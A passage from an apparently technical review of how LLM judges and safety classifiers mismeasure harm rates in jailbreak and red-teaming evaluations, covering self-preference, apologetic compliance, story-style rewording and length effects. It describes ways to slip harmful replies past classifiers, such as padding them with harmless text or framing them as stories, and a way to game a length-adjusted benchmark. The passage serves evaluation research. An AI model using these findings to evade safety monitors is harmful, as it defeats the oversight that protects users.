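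The cutoff mattered for one of the GPT-4o judges, which graded harm from 1 to 5. Counting grades of 3 and above gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, while counting only the top grade, as some published studies do, gave 1.3%. A judge that graded from 0 to 10 gave rates between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cutoff tested, because nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 10. The effect of changing the cutoff depends on how many outputs score near it.

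These results rest on a small number of harmful responses and one person's judgement. The 95% confidence interval for the classifier's sensitivity is about 57% to 90% on Llama 2 and about 22% to 57% on Llama 3. This difference in sensitivity is significant on its own (p ≈ 0.009 by Fisher's exact test), but with eight evaluators, a difference this large is more likely to appear by chance in at least one. After correction for multiple comparisons, the gap between the two models' rates is not significant for the classifier but still is for Moderation (p = 0.03).

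The annotator wrote the labelling criterion after a pilot and fixed it before labelling the final responses. For fake news and other less severe requests, it required that the content could plausibly cause harm, which excluded obvious jokes. Where to draw that line is a matter of opinion, and the classifier's misses are mostly borderline cases. If a stricter annotator had counted none of the 14 missed misinformation responses as harmful, the classifier would have caught 10 of Llama 3's 12 remaining harmful responses, about the same share as on Llama 2. Some of its apparent error could therefore be a difference in definition. Wan and colleagues treat their labels as one explicit reference rather than as ground truth, and add that an annotator may be unable to tell whether an invented claim about an unfamiliar country is false.

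With all eight evaluators, the second attack was 58 to 91 points more effective than the first. Only the comparison between the models, whose true rates were within a point of each other, depended on the choice of evaluator.

### Accuracy by attack, model and harm category

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, whose finding on judges' agreement came up earlier, also measured how accuracy varies with the source of the text. The team ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models, ranging from Google's Gemma 3 1B to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, using 100 requests from HarmBench. People graded 6,642 responses from 1 to 5, and grades of 3 or more counted as harmful. The team labelled 2,370 responses itself and hired labellers for the rest. When it reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, it agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful. By the paper's counts, 1,437 responses were harmful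 and 5,205 harmless. (It prints the percentages the wrong way round.)

For the main test, the team picked 2,746 responses so that half were harmful for every combination of model and attack. On average, the four judges (the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge) did only slightly better than the 50% expected from random guessing. When the models received the original harmful requests with no attack applied, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of the responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 27B.

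On a set that is half harmful, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so Youden's J is twice the accuracy minus 1. The classifier's J was about −0.10 on one model and 0.16 on the other. Accuracy alone can't show which model the judge would favour. Each accuracy is also uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, because the balanced set contains about 137 responses for each combination of model and attack.

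Accuracy also varied between kinds of attack and between harm categories, and it varied widely between individual requests. Keeping only the 41 requests on which the judges did best raised their average accuracy from below 60% to 70%. The team offers those requests as a more reliable benchmark. The benchmark's harm rates should be easier to trust, but they will be of little use for measuring the kinds of harm that judges find hard to recognise.

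Gao had found the same HarmBench classifier to be 90% accurate on a different set of responses. Much of the drop probably comes from how the new sample was chosen. To save labelling effort, the team had people label only responses that another judge, the StrongREJECT classifier, had flagged. The sample therefore contains few ordinary refusals, which are easy to classify, and StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged every harmless response in it. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, list a similar problem in medicine, partial verification bias, which arises when only some patients, often those with a positive test, receive the definitive examination. This sample is too hard to represent a whole benchmark, whereas Ransohoff and Feinstein worried about samples that were too easy. The study is good evidence that judges have trouble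 classifying borderline responses, and that the difficulty varies from model to model, but an evaluator can't use its accuracy figures to correct a harm rate.

Under these labels, a response also counted as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its content was wrong or would not work. A judge looking for usable instructions would disagree with many of those labels.

*AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 models as judges of conversations with AI companions and found them weakest on implicit harms such as manipulation. The models also confused role-play with real aggression, and one wrongly labelled 417 of 465 safe conversations as harmful. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compared three safety classifiers that flagged similar shares of responses overall (14%, 17% and 20%) but differed within categories. ShieldGemma, a Google classifier, flagged far fewer responses about cyberattacks and financial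 crime than the other two, and more about chemical weapons and explosives. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which classifier was right, but a model whose harmful responses are mostly about cyberattacks would look safer if judged by ShieldGemma than by either of the others.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested whether six judges gave the same verdict when a reply was translated into other languages. The judges were more consistent on overt harms such as violence than on financial advice and similar regulated subjects. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the replies came from a single model, which mostly refused the violent requests, so on violence the judges were largely being consistent about refusals.

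### Reweighting by type of failure

An evaluator who knows the types of failure and the judge's sensitivity to each can easily correct the bias in the example of blatant and subtle harms. Experts read the flagged outputs, discard false alarms and sort the rest by type. The evaluator then divides the count for each type by the judge's sensitivity to it, which is 95% for blatant harms and 50% for subtle ones. Model A's 380 blatant and 50 subtle flags become 400 and 100 harmful outputs, Model B's 95 and 200 become 100 and 400, and both models have an estimated harm rate of 5%.

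The weights are only as accurate as the sensitivity estimates used to calculate them. To estimate the judge's sensitivity on subtle harms, the evaluator needs a sample that includes the ones the judge missed, and those are the hardest to find. If the estimate of 50% came from 40 labelled examples, its confidence interval would run from about 35% to 65%, and B's 200 flags for subtle harms could represent between about 310 and 570 harmful outputs. Mulherin and Miller recommend calculating sensitivity and specificity separately for each subgroup, and they name sample size as the main limit on doing so. In the Llama comparison, sorting Llama 3's 26 harmful responses into even three or four types would leave only a handful in each.

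The types must also capture what makes an output hard to judge. Suppose the judge catches 60% of A's subtle harms and 40% of B's, because B's are better hidden, but the evaluator uses the pooled figure of 50% for both. Reweighting would give 5.2% for A and 4.2% for B. That is closer to the truth than the raw rates of 4.4% and 2.55%, but it still shows a gap that doesn't exist. Reweighting also misses any kind of harm that the judge never flags, since there are no flagged cases to multiply.

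Evaluators know some types before the evaluation starts because they wrote or chose the prompts. They can sort outputs by the subject of the request with no extra work, and doing this in the Llama comparison would have identified misinformation as the problem category. But subject is only a rough guide to how hard an output is to judge, because the same request for fake news can produce an obvious joke from one model and a plausible article from another.

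Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, propose a method that doesn't require naming the types of failure. They sort outputs into equal-sized groups by the judge's confidence, use a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's error rates and the model's failure rate in each group, and average the groups' failure rates, weighted by size. In their experiments this reduced the mean squared error of the estimate by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains when labels were few. The method is convenient because the judge's confidence is available for every output. But if the judge confidently passes a subtle harm as harmless, that output goes into the same group as thousands of flat refusals, where a small labelled sample will probably miss it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*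 (2026) lists errors that vary with the difficulty of the example as an unsolved problem for correction methods.

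## Judges that favour their own outputs or similar models

A judge may miss more of one model's harmful outputs because they are harder to recognise, or because the judge is the same model or was trained in much the same way. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs more favourably than a reference standard would, beyond any leniency it shows to every model. A developer that uses its best model as the judge will often be using it to grade itself or a similar model.

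### What looks like self-preference

A judge that gives its own model the lowest harm rate may be right. If that model is the safest one tested, a perfect judge would also give it the lowest rate.

A judge and a model from the same developer may also share a standard of quality. Developers train models to follow their own content policies, and a judge built on such a model tends to apply the same policy. Suppose developer A's policy allows detailed answers about drug doses and developer B's does not. A's judge will pass those answers and B's judge will flag them, each applying its own policy correctly. Once the evaluator chooses a written definition of harm, one of the two judges is making errors, and those errors fall mostly on A's model because it gives more of these answers.

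Models trained on similar data also share gaps in their knowledge. A model that lacks the information that two household chemicals react dangerously may recommend mixing them, and as a judge it would miss the danger in that advice, whichever model gave it. These gaps bias a comparison in the same way as favouritism, but they need a different remedy, because a judge that can't tell which model wrote an output still lacks the knowledge.

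### What leniency does to the harm rates

A judge that is lenient to the model it is built on has lower sensitivity on that model's outputs, a lower false-positive rate, or both. Suppose 5% of model A's outputs and 4% of model B's are harmful, and the evaluator has one judge built on each model. Each judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 1% on the other model's outputs, but a sensitivity of 0.75 and a false-positive rate of 0.5% on its own model's outputs.

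| | Judge built on A | Judge built on B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate for A (true rate 5%) | 4.23% | 5.45% |
| Observed rate for B (true rate 4%) | 4.56% | 3.48% |

The judge built on A ranks the models in the wrong order. If it had the same sensitivity and specificity on A's outputs as on B's, it would have reported a harm rate of 5.45% for A. Its lower sensitivity on A's outputs lowers that figure by 0.75 points, and its higher specificity lowers it by another 0.48. The judge built on B gets the order right but reports a gap of about 2 points when the true gap is 1.

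### Several judges, several models and reference labels

To detect self-preference, an evaluator can have every judge label every model's outputs, and have experts label a sample of the same outputs. The expert labels show how many of A's unflagged outputs were really harmless. If every judge misses 25% of A's harmful outputs, those outputs are probably hard to recognise. If only the judge built on A misses that many, the cause is more likely to be favouritism or a blind spot that the judge shares with its model. Adding judges requires no more expert labels, because the same labels can be used to check every judge.

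Without reference labels, we cannot use the crossed table to distinguish favouritism from a real difference in quality. The four rates above would also appear if A were the safer model, with a true rate of 3.6% against B's 4%, and only the judge built on B were biased. In that case, the judge built on A would err equally on both models, while the judge built on B would be lenient towards B and raise false alarms on 2.3% of A's harmless outputs.

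Agreement between the judges would not show that A is safer either, because two judges that share A's blind spots could both rate it safer even if it is not.

### Choosing between answers

Much of the early evidence comes from pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose between their own summaries and those of another model or a person. When two models judged the same pairs, their average preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%. At least one must have been wrong, but without human preferences for comparison, the study couldn't measure how wrong either was. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Training models to recognise their own text strengthened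 their preference for it.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared AI judges' choices with human verdicts on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. Where people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 as judge agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94.5%). Where they preferred the other model's answer, it agreed in only 118 of 278 (42.5%). The paper's measure of bias is the difference, 0.52. This probably overstates favouritism, because people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, and the other 12% are likely to include many close calls, which any judge would get wrong more often. Most of the other seven judges showed little bias, and three slightly undervalued their own answers.

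Wataoka and colleagues attribute the bias to familiarity. They measured perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a model, and found that most judges favoured low-perplexity texts whether or not they had written them. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. They couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias.

Newer models still favour their own answers when they rank several at once. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, gave 620 questions from practising physicians to eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. The team compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it, so differences in quality between answers cancel out. On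 average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and all eight favoured their own answers to some degree. The reported figures imply that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7.

Ansari and colleagues note that the size of a judge's bias did not follow the quality of its answers, since Claude Opus 5 wrote the best answers and showed a bias of only 0.97. But that was close to the maximum this measure allows for Opus, because the other judges already ranked its answers at about 2.0 on average, so it could have moved them up by at most about one position.

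The benchmark here is the other judges' opinion, because physicians had not finished reviewing the answers. A judge that applied a better medical standard than the rest of the panel would also appear to favour its own answers if it had written them to that standard.

A judge's rankings and scores can show bias in opposite directions. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale, perhaps because it scores all models strictly. A strict judge that flags many of its own model's outputs may still favour that model if it flags other models' outputs even more readily.

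### Judging one output at a time

A judge that flags harmful outputs usually sees one output at a time, so results from pairwise comparisons apply only in part. A slight preference decides the outcome when a judge compares two nearly equal answers, but it changes the label on a single output only if that output is close to the line between harmful and harmless. Another difference is that judges in these studies rated most answers for quality, and a judge that prefers the style of its own answers may still notice harm in them.

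Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, scored single answers using the full crossed design. Nine models answered 596 prompts and scored all the answers, and three people rated each answer on qualities such as completeness and factual accuracy. The team predicted each judge's score from four main components:

judge's score = judge's baseline + slope × human score + self-bias + family bias

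The self-bias term applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family term only to answers from its developer's other models. In the paper's illustration, the slope is 0.8 and the self-bias is 0.25. If people rate the judge's answer and another model's answer at 0.5 each, the judge rates its own at 0.65 and the other at 0.40.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own developer. The effects were small, but the gaps between models were also small, so a self-bias equivalent to a score difference of about 0.02 could decide a comparison between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

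Spiliopoulou and colleagues excluded potentially harmful prompts, so their estimates provide little direct evidence about harm labels. They also warn that human ratings vary, and that the estimated self-bias may be too high if those ratings miss real differences between models.

Some studies asked for yes-or-no verdicts, which are closer to a harm flag. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges decided, without an answer key, whether 39 models' answers to exam questions were correct. The study measured how similar each judge was to each model by how much they agreed on multiple-choice versions of the questions, including on wrong answers, beyond the agreement expected by chance given their accuracy. Judges passed more answers from models similar to themselves. After controlling for the models' accuracy, the correlation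 between similarity and the judges' scores was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

A judge can overrate similar models without favouring them, because it makes the same mistakes they do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* used each judge's own answers as the answer key for other models. A judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, which inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the same provider. It also underrated models more accurate than itself. A judge of harm could similarly miss dangerous errors that it shares with a weaker related model.

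Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, came closer to measuring sensitivity. Twelve models judged their own and each other's outputs against yes-or-no criteria that a program could check, such as whether a reply contained commas or whether code passed a test. Pombal and colleagues measured how often each judge passed outputs that had failed a criterion, then divided the rate for its own outputs by the rate for unrelated models' outputs. If we treat a failed criterion as a harmful output, the result is a ratio of miss rates.

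On instruction-following, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two significantly so. On code, eight judges had ratios significantly above 1. Most of the ratios lay between 1.2 and 2.2, but GPT-5's was 20, partly because it made few mistakes overall, with 97% of its verdicts on code correct. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the outputs by how hard the judges as a whole found them to assess, GPT-5's ratio stayed above 7 in three of the four groups. This check accounts for difficulties that most judges share, but it does not rule out that GPT-5 misread a problem both when writing the code and when checking it.

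A large ratio of miss rates can have a small effect on a harm comparison. If a judge misses 10% of other models' harmful outputs and 15% of its own model's, the ratio is 1.5. But if the true harm rate is 4% for both, the judge's own model appears less harmful by only 0.2 percentage points. Pombal and colleagues did not report how often judges wrongly failed good outputs, an error that can matter more when harm is rare.

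They also tested several judging methods on the instruction-following task and found far more self-preference when judges compared two outputs than when they judged one at a time. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with less objective criteria, GPT-5 gave itself an advantage of about 4 points out of 100, while the Llama judges were harder on their own outputs. The reference verdicts for HealthBench came from a majority vote of five models. Self-preference was stronger for criteria that describe something a reply should not do, which are the nearest equivalent to a harm flag.

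Two studies tested directly for favouritism in harm labels and found no clear sign of it. *CAREBench (2026)*, a child-safety benchmark, compared models' failure rates under each of three judges with those from a panel calibrated against human labels. The judges did not consistently give their own developers' models lower failure rates, and comparisons between models stayed fairly stable except under Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge that agreed least with people. A judge could still be lenient towards its own family without giving it the lowest failure rate, if that family was in fact more harmful.

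*MHSafeEval* has a weaker check for self-preference. A GPT judge and a Gemini judge agreed on harm about as often for GPT-3.5's replies (60%) as for Gemini 2.5's (62%), and the paper treats this as evidence against self-preference. But if each judge were lenient towards models from its own family, agreement would fall for both models' replies, and the two rates could still be similar.

### Hiding the author

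Evaluators can easily remove the model's name from an output, but most of the self-preference that Ansari and colleagues measured appeared with names hidden. When the team showed the names on 200 of the questions, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15. Even without names, judges may respond to an answer's style or formatting.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges (2026)* also removed writing style as a cue by having ten models judge sets of story constraints chosen from a shared list. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made the selections. When selections of equal quality were labelled as the judge's own or another's, scores rose for "self" and fell for "other", whether or not the label was true. Labels had less effect in the study by Ansari and colleagues, possibly because they showed model names, which a judge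 may not connect with itself.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rated an action as less risky when it appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when a user presented the same action. Telling the model that it was the author had little effect by itself. Evaluators should hide names and start a fresh conversation for each verdict, though neither step removes the bias that comes from style or shared blind spots.

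### Choosing an outside judge

A judge from a developer with no model in the comparison cannot prefer its own outputs. In the example with A and B, an outside judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 1% on both models would give harm rates of 5.45% and 4.56%, which puts the models in the right order.

The judge should come from outside both models' families, since Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that judges favour models from their own family as well as their own outputs. An outside judge could still resemble A more than B, however. Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour similar models from other families, and that the mistakes of more capable models are becoming more alike. An evaluator could compare each candidate judge with both models on multiple-choice questions, as Goel and colleagues did, and choose one about equally similar to both, though equal similarity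 on those questions does not guarantee equal error on harmful outputs.

### Panels of judges

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, proposed replacing one large judge with a panel of smaller ones from different model families. The panels performed better than a single large judge, were less biased toward the judges' own models and cost less than a seventh as much.

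Suppose the judge built on A votes with two outside judges, the majority decides, and the judges' errors are independent. The measured harm rates would then be 4.74% for A and 3.92% for B. This restores the right order and most of the true one-point gap, although the judge built on A still lowers A's measured rate slightly. Pombal and colleagues likewise found that a majority vote of five judges reduced self-preference on instruction-following without eliminating it, and that including accurate judges helped more than including judges from different model families.

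AI judges' errors are correlated. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)·r) independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could never provide more information than about 4.8 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges they tested, including judges from different providers. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only if they treated the judges' errors as independent.

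*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes (2026)* found a correlation of 0.39 among its nine judges on a task unrelated to harm, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, and no voting rule can correct a unanimous error. If such errors fall mostly on one model's outputs, the judges' agreement will make a biased gap in harm rates look more reliable than it is.

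Repeated votes from one judge add even less information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement (2026)* estimated that the errors in repeated votes from the same Qwen3 model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one benchmark. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes carry about as much information as one.

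## Length, formatting and refusal style

A judge that resembles neither model can still err at different rates on the two, because models write differently. For example, one model might refuse in a single sentence while another explains at length why the request is dangerous. If these differences change the judge's verdicts but not whether the outputs are harmful, the evaluator will mistake a difference in style for a difference in harm.

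### The arithmetic for one feature

A surface feature biases a comparison only if the judge reacts to it and the models show it at different rates. Suppose a judge flags 0.2% of refusals that simply decline, but 3% of refusals that describe the danger, because the description contains alarming words. All harmless outputs from models A and B are refusals. A describes the danger in 60% of them and B in 10%. The judge's false-positive rates are then

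F_A = 0.40 × 0.2% + 0.60 × 3% = 1.88%

F_B = 0.90 × 0.2% + 0.10 × 3% = 0.48%

As with blatant and subtle harms, the gap is the difference in how often the models show the feature, multiplied by the feature's effect on the judge:

(0.60 − 0.10) × (3% − 0.2%) = 1.4 points

If both models give harmful responses 1% of the time and the judge catches 90% of those responses from each, the observed harm rates are 2.76% for A and 1.38% for B. A looks twice as harmful as B only because it explains its refusals.

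The gap would disappear if both models described the danger equally often. So we can't learn much about a particular comparison from a published finding that a judge dislikes long answers, for example, unless we also know how often each model writes them.

Judges react to surface features partly because those features often accompany harmless text. Models tend to apologise when they refuse, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) point out in *Safer or Luckier?*. If 80% of the safe replies in a labelled test set contained an apology, a judge that only looked for apologies would agree with the human labels most of the time. But it would mark harmful replies as safe when a model apologises and then complies.

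### Four ways to answer a harmful request

| Reply | Reference label | Error it tends to provoke |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | Harmless | Few errors |
| Refusal that explains the danger | Harmless | False alarm, because the explanation repeats the vocabulary of the request |
| Partial help | Depends on the definition of harm | Either error |
| Apology followed by full compliance | Harmful | Missed harm, because the opening looks like a refusal |

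When OpenAI's moderation filter was the judge, its false alarms on refusals made Llama 3 look more harmful than Llama 2. A newer test, *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), found a much weaker effect in 998 refusals of 6 to 95 words, some from models trained to give a fixed refusal and others from models trained to give longer ones. The judge gave 96.3% of them the safest possible score, and the two styles had the same average score after rounding. Longer refusals received slightly worse scores (a correlation of 0.21). The analysis covered only replies that a rubric had already classified as refusals, so it would have missed any refusal that the rubric mistook for compliance.

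Partial help counts as harmful under some definitions but not others. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) lists four meanings of a "successful" attack: the reply violates a policy, the model does not refuse, the reply gives useful assistance, or someone demonstrates that the reply completes the task. Useful assistance with a dangerous activity may require correct and actionable information, while harassing text may be harmful in itself. A reply that gives two vague steps of a ten-step procedure would count as a success under the second meaning but probably not the third.

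Writing the chosen definition into the judge's instructions may not make the judge apply it. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges, both general-purpose models and specialised safety judges. The judges could use new information, but they were unlikely to change their verdicts when given a definition of safety that differed from the one they already applied. An evaluator who changes the definition should check that the verdicts on partial help have changed too.

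In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) proposed that any classifier used to score attacks should first pass a test that includes apologetic compliance, where the model refuses and then does what the user asked. The test also included random harmless paragraphs and harmful text on an unrelated subject. Many of the classifiers then in use handled these cases poorly.

### Adding an apology to the same text

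Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested the effect of an apology on safety judgments. They collected 2,303 pairs of replies to 576 prompts about child sexual abuse material, sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm, and asked 11 judges which reply in each pair was safer, or whether the two were tied. In one experiment, the judges compared each reply with a copy that had an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond added at the start. The rest of the text was the same, so the right answer was always a tie.

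In a second experiment, the two replies in each pair came from different models. The researchers added the apology to every reply from one model and measured how far that model's win rate moved, then did the same for the other model and averaged the two shifts. The next table shows the results for six of the judges. A positive number means the judge favoured the replies with the apology as safer.

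| Judge | Agreement with people | Apology, against its own copy | Apology, against another model | Longer wording, against its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | +97 | +15 | −25 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | +83 | +13 | −14 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 66% | +67 | +10 | −12 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | +66 | +6 | +8 |
| Command R Plus | 62% | −2 | +1 | 0 |
| Command R | 62% | −49 | −8 | +8 |

Given two copies of the same harmful material, one with an apology, GPT-4 Turbo nearly always called the apologetic copy safer. Command R tended to favor the other copy, so swapping one judge for the other could reverse which of two models the bias favors when one apologizes more. How often a judge agreed with people did not predict how much the apology affected it. Command R Plus tied with Command R for the lowest agreement but was almost unaffected, while Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement and was strongly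 affected.

These percentages come from pairwise choices, so they are not miss rates. An apology that decides a choice between two replies might not change the label on a reply judged alone. The second experiment is closer to a real comparison, but the apology appeared in all of one model's replies. If the effect is proportional to the difference in how often the two models apologise, a model that apologises in 50% of its replies, compared with 10% for its rival, would gain about 6 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. That is 40% of the measured 15 points.

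The other alterations mattered less. Adding a made-up authoritative source never noticeably raised a model's win rate and lowered it by up to 8 points, which could put models that cite sources at a disadvantage. Adding a closing offer to help with something else changed win rates by at most 2 points, and making a reply longer without changing its meaning changed them by less than 2.5. The order of the two replies had the largest effect, up to 29 points, but this bias cannot arise when a judge sees one output at a time.

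A majority vote of three judges, chosen partly because their biases opposed each other, was more robust than single judges but still favoured apologies. All the judges were models from 2024 or earlier, so the effects may differ in size for current models.

### The same content in another style

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary harm labels, using 100 replies from a jailbreak benchmark, half of which a majority of three people had labeled harmful. A language model rewrote each reply as a bulleted list, as a news report and as a story. New human labels on the rewritten replies matched the original labels in at least 99% of cases. Four classifiers then judged every version.

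| Judge | Missed harm, original | Missed harm, story | False positives, original | False positives, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 18 of 50 harmful replies when they read like stories, compared with 6 in their original form, a difference that chance would rarely produce. WildGuard's rise from one miss to six is much weaker evidence. Even if the only changes were five replies that it caught in the original and missed in the story, the p-value would be about 0.06.

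Formatting replies as lists raised each classifier's accuracy by only one or two percentage points. The news style had mixed effects. The largest was a rise in the HarmBench classifier's miss rate from 12% to 24%.

When models are rarely harmful, the change in false positives could bias a comparison more than the missed harm that the paper emphasises. Suppose model A always writes in the story style and model B never does, both are harmful 5% of the time, and the HarmBench classifier has the error rates in the table. The classifier would report harm rates of 16.5% for A and 25.3% for B. Unequal false positive rates account for 7.6 points of that 8.8-point gap, and unequal sensitivity accounts for the other 1.2. The harmless replies in this test were probably harder to judge than those in an ordinary benchmark, so the gap there would be smaller.

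The experiment also measures false positives too roughly to show how storytelling affects a benchmark with low harm rates. The classifier flagged 11 of the 50 harmless originals and 7 of the 50 stories, a difference that could easily be chance. An evaluator would need far more harmless replies than harmful ones to measure the effect.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study whose judge flagged broken responses as harmful. These responses contained only the special markers a model emits for unknown text or the end of a reply. The researchers filtered them out. Otherwise, a model that produced more of them than its rival would have looked more harmful.

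### Length and truncation

Longer outputs can raise the false-positive rate because they give the judge more text to misread. If each harmless paragraph had a 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm, independently of the others, a three-paragraph reply would trigger at least one 0.3% of the time and a twenty-paragraph reply 2.0% of the time. A verbose model would then have a higher measured harm rate than an equally safe terse one.

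Longer text can also make harm harder to detect. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found that as text grew longer, language models became worse at picking out hateful, offensive or toxic sentences mixed with harmless ones. The texts were artificial inputs, not replies from a model under test. Eiras and colleagues attacked the HarmBench classifier by appending harmless text to replies, and its miss rate rose from 12% to 94% as they lengthened that text.

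The direction of the bias therefore depends on what makes the reply long. Adding harmless text around a harmful passage led judges to miss the passage. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant expressed the same content in more words, most of the judges whose ratings changed rated the longer version as less safe.

Evaluators also limit length by capping how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may generate. Early jailbreak studies often counted an attack as successful unless the output contained a stock refusal phrase. Mazeika and colleagues found in 2024 that, with this kind of scoring, the cap could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. Earlier papers used different caps, so their results were not comparable. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the cap at 512 tokens in their benchmark, HarmBench.

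Measured success fell as outputs grew longer, and Chouldechova and colleagues think a plausible cause is judge error that varies with length. With phrase matching, this likely happens because a longer output has more text in which a refusal phrase can appear. If the phrase comes from a late refusal, the longer output corrects a false positive, but if it comes from a polite warning added to a harmful answer, the judge misses the harm.

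Capping reply length can bias measured harm rates even when the judge is perfect. Suppose 4% of a model's full replies are harmful, but a quarter of those become harmful only after the 300th token. With a 300-token cap, a perfect judge would report 3%. Another model with the same true rate would look worse if its replies became harmful sooner. The evaluator is now measuring harm in the first 300 tokens rather than in full replies, and correcting for judge error can't recover the missing text.

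Some studies still cap reply length differently for different models. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allowed 300 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B and 500 for GPT-4.1 mini. Anyone comparing the two models' attack success rates would need to know whether the harmful replies tended to finish within 300 tokens.

### Adjusting for length

The best-known statistical adjustment comes from benchmarks of answer quality. AlpacaEval has a judge compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, and reports how often the judge prefers the model's answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that length could easily sway the result. The baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, scores 50% against itself by definition. It scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when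 told to give as much detail as possible.

Their remedy was to predict the judge's preferences with a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a preference as a sum of terms:

log-odds that the judge prefers the model = model term + φ·tanh(d) + instruction term

The model term measures how good the model's answers are relative to the baseline's, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. In the middle term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so very large differences add little more than large ones. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the judge's preference for that model depends on length.

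After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set d to zero and average the predicted preferences over all instructions. This estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 1, the instruction term is zero and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer. The log-odds are then −0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36, which gives the model a 59% chance of winning. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.4 and the chance is 40%.

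With this adjustment, the baseline's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% when it was instructed to be concise or detailed. The correlation between AlpacaEval's and Chatbot Arena's rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

The adjustment also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut nearly all answers down to a few characters and leave only the best ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the bad answers' poor results to their short length. When the researchers did this to GPT-4's answers, the adjusted score was 25.9%, compared with 3.7% before adjustment. Adding a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes as much of the poor performance as possible to the model, lowered the adjusted score to 12.2%.

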